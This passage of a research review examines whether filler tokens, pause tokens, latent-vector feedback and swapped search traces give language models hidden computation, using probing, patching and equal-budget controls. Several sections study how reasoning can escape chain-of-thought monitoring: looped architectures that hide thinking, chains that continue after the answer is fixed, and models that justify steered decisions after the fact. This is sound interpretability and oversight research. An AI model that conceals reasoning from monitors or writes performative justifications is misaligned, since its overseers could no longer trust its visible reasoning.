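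### A different picture from Qwen3-235B

Baherwani and colleagues studied Qwen3-235B's internal activity while it counted variables in code. Animal names helped a lot on this task and Fibonacci numbers only a little, so the researchers looked for what the animal names provide that the numbers do not.

The first experiment varied the order of the filler. Fifty tokens of animal names followed by 50 of Fibonacci numbers kept most of the gain from 100 tokens of animal names. The reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. The start of the filler therefore matters more than the end, perhaps because every later filler position can attend to it.

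Next they used activation patching. At one layer at a time, they copied the residual stream at the filler positions from a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers, and calculated

recovery = (patched − Fibonacci) / (animals − Fibonacci)

where each term is an accuracy. A recovery of 1 means that the patch provides the full advantage of animal names. Patches at layers 0 to 30 gave recoveries between 0.93 and 1.14. Recovery then fell to 0.79 at layer 40, 0.54 at layer 50 and 0.40 at layer 60, and it was slightly below zero from layer 70 onwards.

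Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises in the early layers. The high recovery values there are weak evidence for this. At layer 0, the vectors contain little more than each token's identity, so patching them is almost the same as putting animal names in the prompt. That should recover nearly everything regardless of where the useful computation happens.

The decline after layer 30 is more informative. A patch at layer 50 cannot change what later positions already received from the filler in lower layers. The falling recovery therefore suggests that later positions receive most of the information they use from the filler between about layers 30 and 70, out of 94. Baherwani and colleagues interpret the negative values at the end to mean that late vectors from animal names are harmful, but values this small could also be noise around zero.

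The third method was linear probing. For each layer, Baherwani and colleagues averaged the vectors over the whole filler and trained a simple classifier to predict the correct answer from the average. Chance accuracy is 20%.

| Layer | No filler | Animal names | Fibonacci numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 15 | 48.7% | 59.3% | 50.0% |
| 30 | 53.3% | 67.3% | 54.0% |
| 45 | 41.3% | 60.7% | 51.3% |
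| 60 | 56.7% | 65.3% | 53.3% |
| 75 | 56.0% | 70.0% | 54.7% |
| 90 | 48.0% | 69.3% | 44.7% |

From layer 15 onwards, the vectors at the animal names contain more information about the answer than those at the Fibonacci numbers. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 150 problems, which would give each a standard error of about 4 points. The gap at layer 15 could then be noise, but the 15-point gap at layer 75 probably isn't. Baherwani and colleagues point out that a probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it.

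In DeepSeek-V3, particular facts are held at particular filler positions, and transplanting a dozen positions works nearly as well as transplanting all of them. In Qwen3-235B, neither patching nor probing a single position gave a meaningful result, and Baherwani and colleagues describe the useful signal as spread over the whole filler. These findings are compatible because a dozen positions are far more than one. When Brauer and colleagues used stricter thresholds, which selected fewer positions, their transplants recovered less.

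The experiments also test different things. Brauer and colleagues kept the dots and swapped the question behind them, to test whether the filler carries information about the question. Baherwani and colleagues swapped one filler for another, to test why animal names work better than Fibonacci numbers. The animal names might hold better intermediate results, or they might only put the model in a better state to answer. Baherwani and colleagues accept that early-layer vectors could steer later computation without containing any results. On multiplication, Qwen3-235B kept its gain even when the filler could not attend to the question. Both effects may therefore exist, in proportions that vary by model.

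### Compressed weights and values without names

Most of the evidence from inside DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 comes from compressed copies, which store most of their weights in 4 bits each so that they fit on a few graphics processors. Brauer and colleagues checked that the compressed copies still gain from filler. They also repeated the two-fact decoding on DeepSeek-V3's official 8-bit version. Both facts were among the ten highest-ranked numbers in 63.6% of correctly answered questions for the 8-bit version and 63.1% for the compressed copy, although the second fact was clearest four positions later in the 8-bit version. The transplants were done only on the compressed DeepSeek-V3.

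The evidence also covers few models. Kimi K2.5 encodes the facts in much the same way as Kimi K2, but Brauer and colleagues decoded it on only one task, with its written reasoning turned off.

More fundamentally, the logit lens can show only what the model's vocabulary can express. A Jacobian lens gave the same values at the same positions and layers in DeepSeek-V3, but it also reads the vectors through the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that in Claude models the part of a vector that the Jacobian lens can put into words accounts for no more than 10% of the vector's variance, though that part has a disproportionate influence on what the model reports.

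Brauer and colleagues picked tasks whose intermediate results are numbers, cities or elements, and their experiments gave the models no incentive to hide these results. An intention to deceive would be harder to find than the number 74, because it need not correspond to any single token. A set of possible answers with a probability for each would be harder still. Even counting variables may be difficult to follow with this method, since the model must track which names have already appeared.

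## Pause tokens added in training, and as a control for latent reasoning

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 gain from dots although nobody trained them to. A developer can also train a model with filler, using a special pause token that never occurs in ordinary text. Goyal and colleagues did this in 2023 with two small transformers, of 130 million and about 1 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether dots had failed in earlier tests because the models had never learned to use the extra positions.

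### Training with pauses

The pause token adds only one learned vector to the model. During pretraining, Goyal and colleagues inserted copies of it at random places, so that pauses made up 10% of the text. Suppose two of them fall before the last word of "The kettle is on the stove". An ordinary model predicts "stove" at the second "the". With the pauses, training skips the model's outputs there and at the first pause, and scores its prediction at the second pause. The model therefore has two more positions to prepare the next word, and it never has to predict a pause.

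They then fine-tuned the models on nine tasks, with 10 or 50 pauses between each question and its answer, and scored only the answer. At test time, they added the same number of pauses and read the model's output only after the last one.

The table shows percentage scores for four versions of the larger model, which differ in when pauses were added to their input. For versions with pauses at test time, the score is the better of the results with 10 and 50 pauses.

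| Task | Never | Fine-tuning only | Pretraining only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | 36.4 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 26.9 | 28.8 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
| Natural Questions (recalling facts) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| GSM8K | 7.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| HellaSwag | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

The model trained with pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning beat the ordinary model on eight of the nine tasks. The gain on SQuAD was large, but it disappeared in the 130-million-parameter model. The gain on GSM8K was one point, or about 13 questions, and only 0.2 points with 50 pauses. Pauses in fine-tuning alone gave small gains on about five tasks and lowered the GSM8K score. Goyal and colleagues conjecture that ordinary pretraining biases a model towards quick computation, and that fine-tuning comes too late to change this.

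Ten pause tokens after a 100-token question add about as much computation to this 24-layer model as two extra layers would. Goyal and colleagues argue that two extra layers would not have raised the SQuAD score nearly as much, but they did not train a 26-layer model.

With the pauses placed before the question, the SQuAD score was 44.0%, still well above the 36.4% without pauses. This result is hard to interpret because attention within the question part of the prompt runs in both directions in these fine-tuned models, so pauses at the front can attend to the question too. In an ordinary language model, where they could not, the result would suggest that part of the gain has nothing to do with computation on the question.

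They also removed the pauses at test time from the model that had trained with them throughout, and its scores fell sharply. This drop exaggerates what the pauses contribute, because a model that has only ever answered after ten pauses is now answering in an unfamiliar format. A comparison with a separate model that never saw pauses is fairer.

### Learning when to answer

In Goyal and colleagues' method, the model does not control when it answers. It has no information about how many pauses are coming, and it may already be able to predict the next word before the first pause. In *Catch Your Breath*, Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025) let the model output a "don't know" token instead of an answer, which postpones the decision until the next pause.

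With one pause per word, let *t*₁ be the probability that the model gives the right word at once, *t*₂ the probability that it gives the right word after the pause, and *d* the probability of "don't know" at the first step. Training then maximises the logarithm of

(1 − *d*) × *t*₁ + *d* × *t*₂

If *t*₁ is 0.2, *t*₂ is 0.5 and *d* is 0.9, this comes to 0.02 + 0.45 = 0.47. Raising *d* to 1 would bring it to 0.50, so training pushes the model to wait. If *t*₁ were larger than *t*₂, training would push the model to answer at once.

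Galashov and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma models on web text with up to three pauses after every token. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, so lower is better. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, perplexity was 10.67 without pauses. With three pauses, it was 10.36 using the older training method and 10.13 using the new one. Repeated runs differed by at most 0.005.

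The last two models process the same text with the same number of pauses, so the difference between 10.36 and 10.13 comes from the training objective and how the experimenter reads out the answer, not from the amount of computation. The new model also saves no computation by answering early, because Galashov and colleagues always insert all the pauses. A small gain from pause tokens may therefore reflect a poor training method more than a limit on what the positions could do.

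Another baseline, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, was trained on ordinary sequences four times as long, which took as much training computation as three pauses per token. Its perplexity was still higher than that of the new method with a single pause. Extra training computation is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, but the baseline still had only one position per token at test time.

Unlike Goyal and colleagues, they got a clear benefit from adding pauses only in fine-tuning. They suggest three possible reasons: their pauses come after every token, each pause in a row has its own identity, and all pauses in a row share one position number. The amount of training may also matter, since one pass through their data covers about 13 billion tokens of general text, which is closer to a second round of pretraining than to fine-tuning on a single task.

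Late training has had less success with ordinary filler. Baherwani and colleagues tried both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on Qwen3-235B, and neither produced a lasting gain. That result fits the conjecture that pretraining is decisive, but the Gemma results show that later training can work. One plausible reason for the difference is that the Gemma models got more feedback, with a training signal for every word of ordinary text, while Qwen3-235B's reinforcement learning rewarded only a correct final answer.

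### Gains that come from training

A model trained with pause tokens can outperform one trained without them even if it computes nothing useful at the pause positions, because the pauses also change what the model learns at the tokens around them. *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in fine-tuning.

Their first experiment used a two-layer transformer and sequences of numbers from 0 to 36, in which a fixed rule turns each number into the next. The model learned one set of rules and then a second. When the second set came with a pause after every number, the model learned it just as well and forgot much less of the first. Its loss on the old sequences, measured without pauses, was about 1.5, compared with about 6 after ordinary training. Guessing evenly among the 37 numbers would give 3.6. In a longer version of the experiment,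 the losses were 2.7 and 5.8, so the fourfold advantage that Kim and colleagues emphasise fell to about twofold.

This result has a simple alternative explanation. The two sets of rules conflict, so without pauses the model has to unlearn one to learn the other. In the pause condition, only the new sequences contain pauses, so the model could use them as a label for which rules apply. This would still be an effect of training, but it would not mean that pauses generally protect earlier knowledge.

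The second experiment examined how pauses affect what the model represents at a neighbouring token. In a written solution, the model normally has to predict the first word of the next step at the full stop that ends the current one. If a pause follows the full stop, the model makes that prediction at the pause instead, so the vector at the full stop can hold other information. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 3,000 synthetic maths problems and trained a linear probe to read each step's result from the full stop. The probe was right 28.2% of the time after training with pauses, 13.3% after training without them, and 18.2% before fine-tuning. For the result of the following step, the figures were 10.4%, 6.2% and 7.5%.

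They then fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on written maths solutions. Adding pauses between the steps raised the average score on five benchmarks by 1.7 to 6.3 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Some of this gain is probably noise. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, 2.0 of the 2.5 points gained come from AMC23, where the pause-trained model solved four more of the 40 competition problems.

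The placement of the pauses mattered more than their number. Each version in the table below had the same number of pauses, except ordinary fine-tuning, which had none.

| Placement in training | Average maths score |
|---|---|
| No pauses | 51.4% |
| After the question | 50.5% |
| At random in the solution | 49.7% |
| Before words the model finds unlikely | 46.4% |
| Between steps | 53.9% |
| Between steps, with the model also trained to predict the pauses | 51.3% |

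Reinforcement learning separated the effects of training and test-time computation more cleanly. The models wrote their solutions without pauses, and Kim and colleagues inserted pauses only when calculating parameter updates, so any real benefit must come through training. Rewards rose faster in both models, and final average scores were 1.3 points higher in one and 0.4 points higher in the other. Those final gains could be due to chance, since the 0.4-point gain depends on three AMC23 problems.

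This leaves some doubt about what caused Goyal and colleagues' results. Their model with pauses only in pretraining did little better than the ordinary one on SQuAD, so pretraining with pauses does not by itself explain the 19.5-point gain. The pauses in fine-tuning could have both improved the model's training and given it more computation at test time, and their experiment does not separate the two effects.

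### Feeding vectors back: Coconut and its pause control

Researchers also use pause tokens to test methods of latent reasoning, in which a model carries intermediate steps in its vectors and not in words. One of the best-known methods is Coconut, by Hao and colleagues. A Coconut model writes no token for a reasoning step. It uses the last layer's vector directly as the input to the next position:

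input at position *t* + 1 = last-layer vector at position *t*

The vector can carry far more information than a single word, and the result of one full pass through the layers becomes the input to the next. Each such position therefore adds serial depth to a Coconut model. With six of them, the 12-layer GPT-2 can run a computation through up to 7 × 12 = 84 layers in sequence before it answers.

To train such a model, the developer starts with written solutions and replaces more of the reasoning with latent positions at each stage. If the finished model does well, the cause could be the feedback, the six extra positions or the staged training. A control called pause-as-thought keeps the positions and the stages but fills the positions with learned tokens that are the same for every question. Without feedback, the longest chain of computation is again 12 layers.

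Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained both kinds of model from GPT-2, along with three others. The first learned ordinary written reasoning. The second, CODI, also feeds vectors back, but learns by imitating its own written reasoning instead of in stages. The third was a Coconut model whose training sometimes jumped between stages. The researchers tested the models on GSM8K problems and ProsQA questions, which require following links through a network of made-up categories. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the six positions in place and with all of them removed at test time.

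| Model | ProsQA | Positions removed | GSM8K | Positions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 79.0 | – | 41.9 | – |
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

On ProsQA, Coconut beats written reasoning by 19 points, but the pause-as-thought control comes within 2.6 points of Coconut (13 of the 500 questions) without feeding hidden states back into the model. Coconut's lead over written reasoning is therefore not strong evidence for latent reasoning. Coconut and the control also do just as well with their six latent or pause positions removed, so neither needs the extra computation. Most of their advantage over written reasoning probably comes from the staged training.

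On GSM8K, by contrast, Coconut scores 9.3 points higher than pause-as-thought, and 6.4 points higher in a repeat with the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 (33.2% against 26.8%). Coconut and pause-as-thought have the same positions and stages, so this is reasonable evidence that the feedback helps with arithmetic, as one would expect for problems whose steps depend on one another.

The scores with positions removed are a poor guide to how much computation the model did at those positions. On GSM8K, the Coconut model with mixed stages improves by 8 points without its positions. The ordinary Coconut model falls to 7.7%, far below the 21.4% that pause-as-thought scores without its positions. Neither number measures how well the model would have done if it had trained without the positions from the start. To isolate the effect of extra positions, an experimenter would need to train one more model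 through the same stages, with nothing in place of the missing steps, and subtract its score from that of pause-as-thought.

Aswal and colleagues also used the control to check claims about what happens inside latent reasoning models. Hao and colleagues had interpreted Coconut's vectors as a search that considers several branches of the network at once and gradually settles on the right one, but pause-as-thought shows the same pattern without feedback. On GSM8K, researchers had used the logit lens to find intermediate results in CODI's vectors and interpreted them as a hidden scratchpad. In the GPT-2 models, the logit lens shows such results more often in pause-as-thought than in CODI, although pause-as-thought solves far fewer problems. The transplants in DeepSeek-V3 are therefore more convincing than the lens readings alone.

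A model can also be influenced by positions that it does not need. In the GPT-2 versions of Coconut and pause-as-thought, removing the latent positions changed almost nothing. But when Aswal and colleagues strongly amplified the directions in the vectors at those positions that most affected the loss, many ProsQA answers changed. The models may have more than one way to reach an answer. All the models in the study are small and have only six latent positions, so the relative contributions of feedback, positions and training could be different in a large model.

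### Recurrent depth and the limits of counting tokens

Looping, also called recurrent depth, adds serial depth within a single position. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved GPT-6 Astra's performance but would make less of the model's thinking visible. Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune, identified the technique as recurrent depth and reported that OpenAI used it for part of the model's architecture. OpenAI disputes The Information's reporting, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

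The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* distinguishes Astra's likely design, a looped transformer, from Coconut's recurrence. Coconut passes a vector from one position to the next, while a looped transformer repeats its layers at the same position. A looped model that writes out its reasoning therefore still produces a readable token between one position and the next, but it can do more dependent steps before each token.

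Looping breaks the rule that a model's arithmetic is proportional to its token count. If *B* is the number of active parameters in the repeated layers, *A* the number in the other layers, and *r* the number of passes through the repeated ones, then for *n* tokens

operations ≈ 2 × (*A* + *r* × *B*) × *n*

A hypothetical model has 60 layers and 20 billion active parameters, half of them in 30 layers that run eight times. Each token requires 2 × (10 + 80) = 180 billion operations, compared with 40 billion if every layer ran once. The longest chain of sequential layer computations grows from 60 to 30 + 8 × 30 = 270. One hundred filler tokens would require 18 trillion operations in the looped model and 4 trillion in the unlooped one, a difference that token counts don't measure.

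A looped model can also fit a much longer calculation into its immediate answer than a standard transformer can, so the gap between an immediate answer and a chain of thought may shrink even if the model's written reasoning is as good as before. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers (2026) found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. They expect this and other trends to make models harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Hashim's *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), said that the news about Astra, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

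If the number of passes through a model's layers can vary from token to token, filler and written reasoning of the same length may take different amounts of computation within one model. For example, a dot might get two passes and a difficult word sixteen. A developer could fix the number of passes in every condition or report it alongside the token count, but outside researchers can do neither with a closed model. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports zero hidden reasoning tokens, which is evidence that Astra wrote nothing before its answers but does not limit how many times it could have run its layers.

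## Controls that match the token budget but change what the tokens say

Replacing a chain of thought with fixed filler removes both its relevant content and its serial feedback, in which each generated token is fed back into the first layer, so this control can't separate their effects. To separate them, researchers have trained models to generate irrelevant text, which removes the content but keeps the feedback. They have also compared one long chain with several short ones of the same total length, so that the text is still relevant but each chain has fewer tokens generated in sequence.

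A model may use a generated token for something other than its English meaning, so the content of the text can differ from the information fed back to the model. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes generated tokens as carrying state from one forward pass to the next.

### Search traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find routes through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each model reads the start, the goal and the position of every wall, then writes a trace of a search through the maze, followed by a route. The route counts as correct if it reaches the goal without crossing a wall.

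The traces come from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the one with the lowest

*f* = *g* + *h*

where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. The line "create 3 4 c5 c7" adds the cell at (3, 4) to the list, with *g* = 5 and *h* = 7. A program can check every such line, which is not possible with ordinary written reasoning.

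For the swapped condition, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the traces among the 500,000 training problems, so each example contained one maze, a search through a different maze, and the correct route through the first maze. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test mazes that each model solved. Corridor mazes have exactly one route between any two cells, random-wall mazes have walls in 30% to 50% of cells, and cave mazes are carved out by a random walk.

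| Training mazes | Training traces | Corridors | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors | None | 10.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Corridors | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Corridors | Swapped | 83.3 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did at least as well as the models trained on correct traces. They did far better on random-wall mazes, and a repeat with different starting parameters gave a similar result (86.8% against 64.9%).

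The swapped models may have done better partly because correct traces are harder to write. About a third of the traces from models trained on correct traces broke the format, compared with 4% to 10% of those from the swapped models. Valmeekam and colleagues also report that models often reached the 32,000-token limit without producing a valid route. A model can fail because it makes mistakes during a long search, even if the search would have helped.

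The 73-point gain over training without traces is harder to interpret. A model that had learned the swapped data perfectly would write traces unrelated to the maze it was solving, so at test time they could help only in the ways that filler can. But the traces also gave the model many more tokens to learn from during training, and even a search through the wrong maze shows which cells are next to each other. A third model, trained with fixed filler of the same length, would help separate these effects, but the main comparison does not include one.

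Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions raised the swapped model's score on corridor mazes from 83.3% to 99.5%, and the correct-trace model's from 79.9% to 89.6%. The swapped model's traces remained invalid throughout, but the checker tests only whether a trace is a legal A* search of the maze, so it would miss any other encoding the model had learned to write in the same format.

### The case against calling the tokens "thinking"

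Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper revised in June 2026, use the maze results to argue that researchers should stop describing these tokens as thoughts. They point to an experiment with 50,000 training mazes in which only some of the traces were swapped. Accuracy was high when all the traces were correct or all were swapped, and dipped to between 60% and 65% when a quarter to three quarters were swapped. They suggest that a model needs a consistent pattern in its training data more than it needs meaningful steps. (A mixed data set also contains fewer examples of each kind, which could explain some of the dip.)

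As an alternative, they propose treating the tokens as learned additions to the prompt. If *T* is the task and *A* the added text, training favours any *A* for which

P(correct answer given *T* + *A*) > P(correct answer given *T*)

Nothing in this condition requires *A* to make sense to a person.

Kambhampati and colleagues also think the usual description is harmful. DeepSeek's researchers treated the word "aha" in their R1 model's output as a sign of sudden insight, but the only certain difference at the model's next pass is one more token in the context. In one study, showing people a model's reasoning made them trust its answer more, whether or not the answer was right. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore recommend checking solutions directly instead of judging them by the reasoning. They also warn against treating length as a measure of effort. A model trained on corridor mazes solved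 only 5 of 100 trivial grids with no maze in them, and often wrote extremely long traces for them.

The paper's claim is narrower than its title suggests. It accepts that the tokens can have a meaning people can interpret, but argues that they need not, and that users should not rely on their having one. The results with swapped traces support this claim for mazes, but they do not show that a model trained on useful reasoning ignores the content of its reasoning.

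### Whether the result carries over

The obvious reply is that small models trained on a single task may not represent general reasoning models. Valmeekam and colleagues' own test of a larger model supports the reply. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a general language model, on 50,000 corridor mazes:

| Training traces | Corridors | Mazes with longer corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
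| Correct | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Swapped | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

They describe these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, because swapped traces raised accuracy on corridor mazes from the original model's 1.3% to 98.0%. But training without any traces raised it to 99.7%, so the swapped traces themselves gave no benefit here. Correct traces, however, added 21 points on the mazes with longer corridors.

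Swapped traces also failed to help on arithmetic word problems. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained 124-million-parameter models on generated problems in which each quantity depends on others, such as the number of organs in each animal and the number of animals in each marsh. The training problems took up to 15 operations. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

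| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | Exactly 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 |

The 81.7% is lower than the 87.6% for models that wrote no trace, so most of the short problems evidently don't need one. On 15-operation problems, correct traces added 74 points and swapped traces took away 5, so extra tokens did not help without relevant content.

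The scrambled traces show that relevant content can help even when part of it is unreadable. The model learned to write a jumble of words and numbers followed by normal sentences, and it still scored 50 points more than with no trace. The jumble contained the right names and values, though, and the later sentences were intact. Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating directly from their small models to the most capable ones.

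*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested general reasoning models by editing their finished reasoning chains. Replacing the chain with filler lowered the accuracy of four open models on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 points. The largest, Qwen3-32B, lost 82 points on the AIME 2024 competition problems. Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling its tokens was as harmful as deleting the chain.

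These models depend on the text of their chains, but a finished chain usually states the answer, so the model may only have to find and copy it. When He and colleagues kept the first half of each of Qwen3-32B's chains on AIME 2024, the model got 33% of the problems right, and 38% of those halves already contained the answer. The experiment therefore does not show that the model used the intermediate steps as a reader would. It also tests what a trained model relies on, unlike the maze experiment, which tests what a model can learn to do without.

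An experiment with small transformers by He and colleagues avoids the copying problem, because a known theoretical limit on serial depth predicts the effect of removing the chain. The model had to compute the product of up to 128 elements of a 60-element mathematical group, which is like tracking an object through a series of rotations. With a chain, it was always right. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced the chain, it was right 1.5% to 1.9% of the time, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing, as the limit predicts.

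### Eight short answers or one long chain

A model can also spend a token budget on several independent attempts at the same question. In majority voting, the model chooses tokens with some randomness in each attempt, and the most common answer becomes the final answer. Every attempt contains relevant reasoning in the usual format, but none can build on another.

Suppose the budget is 4,000 tokens and the model is DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 61 layers.

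| | Eight answers of 500 tokens | One chain of 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Operations, leaving out attention | 296 trillion | 296 trillion |
| Longest run of layers in sequence | 500 × 61 = 30,500 | 4,000 × 61 = 244,000 |

The arithmetic is the same, but the long chain can be eight times as serial. (It also needs about eight times as many attention comparisons between generated tokens, so the budgets match less exactly than the token counts suggest.)

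Voting strengthens whatever tendency the model already has. If a question has two possible answers and each attempt is right 60% of the time, eight votes with ties broken at random are right 71% of the time. If each attempt is right 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 29%. Voting doesn't help with a calculation that never fits into 500 tokens.

This makes voting a good test of whether a task needs long serial computation. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) used it on a task that requires carrying out many steps in order. The researchers sampled enough votes from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to match the token count of its chain of thought. Voting helped slightly but performed far worse than chain of thought. The researchers note that voting has been much more competitive in mathematics and common-sense reasoning.

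In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), one attempt of about 60,000 tokens solved about 34% of competitive programming problems. With 160,000 tokens, independent attempts solved about 45%, and repeatedly checking and revising one attempt solved about 49%. Independent attempts therefore achieved about 11 of the 15 points gained, without a longer chain. The remaining 4 points may come from serial computation, or from the chance to read and correct earlier work, which independent attempts lack.

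### Forcing a model to think longer, or not at all

Other equal-budget studies find that parallel attempts do much better than a single long chain. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) allowed 16,000 tokens per question and found that parallel attempts gave about 22% higher accuracy than one chain forced to continue. Much of the disagreement between studies seems to come from how experimenters lengthen the chain.

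The usual way to control the length of a model's reasoning is budget forcing, which *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes. The experimenter can shorten the reasoning by inserting the marker that ends it, which forces the model to answer. The experimenter can also lengthen it by blocking that marker, and can add the word "Wait" so the model continues.

Forcing a model to keep reasoning after it would have stopped preserves the serial feedback and adds computation, but it often makes answers worse. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) tested this on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Average reasoning length rose from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens while accuracy fell steadily. The researchers found that forcing models to continue encouraged them to reconsider their reasoning and overwrite useful partial work. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) found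 that forcing eight models to continue lowered 55 of 64 translation scores.

A fall of this kind shows that more tokens do not help by themselves, even when the model writes them. It is weak evidence of how useful a long chain is when the model has learned to write one. *L1* (2025) trained models with reinforcement learning to control the length of their reasoning, and found that voting over parallel answers was almost always worse than a longer chain with the same total number of tokens. An equal-budget test should therefore compare parallel answers with chains of a length the model has learned to write.

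Comparing models with and without their reasoning section can also mislead. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) found that models did better without it when both conditions had about 800 tokens. But 800 tokens are enough to work through a problem in the reply itself, so skipping the section is not the same as answering immediately. With such a small budget, a model that usually reasons at length may also have to answer before its reasoning is complete. The comparison shows that when tokens are limited, a short written solution can work better than the start of a long one.

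### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

Matching token counts assumes that all the tokens in a chain contribute to the answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B with multiple-choice questions. At many points in each chain, they tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways:

- A probe trained on the model's internal vectors predicted the choice.
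- The researchers cut the chain off and made the model answer.
- Another language model read the text so far and reported whether it indicated an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the reader could find an answer in the text. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 chains, the probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction never changed.

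The gap between the probe and the reader was smaller on the difficult science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Boppana and colleagues measured this gap as the difference in how fast the two accuracies rose along the chain. A difference of 0 means they rose at the same rate, as one would expect if the written steps were producing the answer. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the amount of surplus reasoning depends on the model as well as the difficulty.

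Even when a probe can predict the answer partway through a chain, the rest of the chain may still affect that answer. On one question about Python, the probe predicted an answer based on Python 2 until step 38, when the text turned to Python 3 and the prediction changed. Stopping early is a more direct test. When Boppana and colleagues took the probe's answer as soon as it was 95% confident, they kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on MMLU-Redux and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, with a threshold of 80%, they also kept 97% of the accuracy and used half as many tokens.

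On easy questions, filler as long as the full chain of thought may provide several times as many token positions as the useful part of the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues made their filler as long as the longest of 100 chains, so a shortage of positions is unlikely to explain their null results.

The results also bear on the dispute about "aha" moments. Phrases that signal realisation, reconsideration or a change of direction appeared in 4.5% of steps in ordinary DeepSeek-R1 chains, but in 2.0% of steps in chains where the probe was confident throughout. Such phrases carry some information about the model's internal state, though Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between when the phrases appeared and when the probe's prediction changed.

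Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found a similar pattern in decisions about whether to use an external tool. A probe could sometimes predict the decision before the model wrote any reasoning. Changing the vectors along the direction that encoded the decision reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The model often justified the new choice in its written reasoning.

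### What each control preserves

Every control differs from an ordinary chain of thought in more than one way, so comparing two controls with each other can be more informative. For instance, one model could be trained on fixed filler and another on swapped traces of the same length. If both reached the same accuracy, the variety and familiar look of the generated traces would probably not matter. Training can also make filler familiar, as it does for pause-as-thought.

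| Control | Token count | Serial feedback | Relevant content | Familiar format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed filler | Yes, if the experimenter matches the length | No | No | Only after training with it |
| Problem repeats | Roughly, in multiples of the question's length | No | The question, but no reasoning | Mostly, since it is ordinary text |
| Swapped traces | Roughly | Yes, but training does not teach the model to carry useful information in it | No | Yes, after training |
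| Parallel samples | Yes, in total | Only within each sample | Yes | Yes, if short answers are normal for the model |
| Forced length | No, the experimenter changes it | Yes | Yes, but added text may repeat or undo earlier work | Partly, because the model stops or continues where it normally would not |
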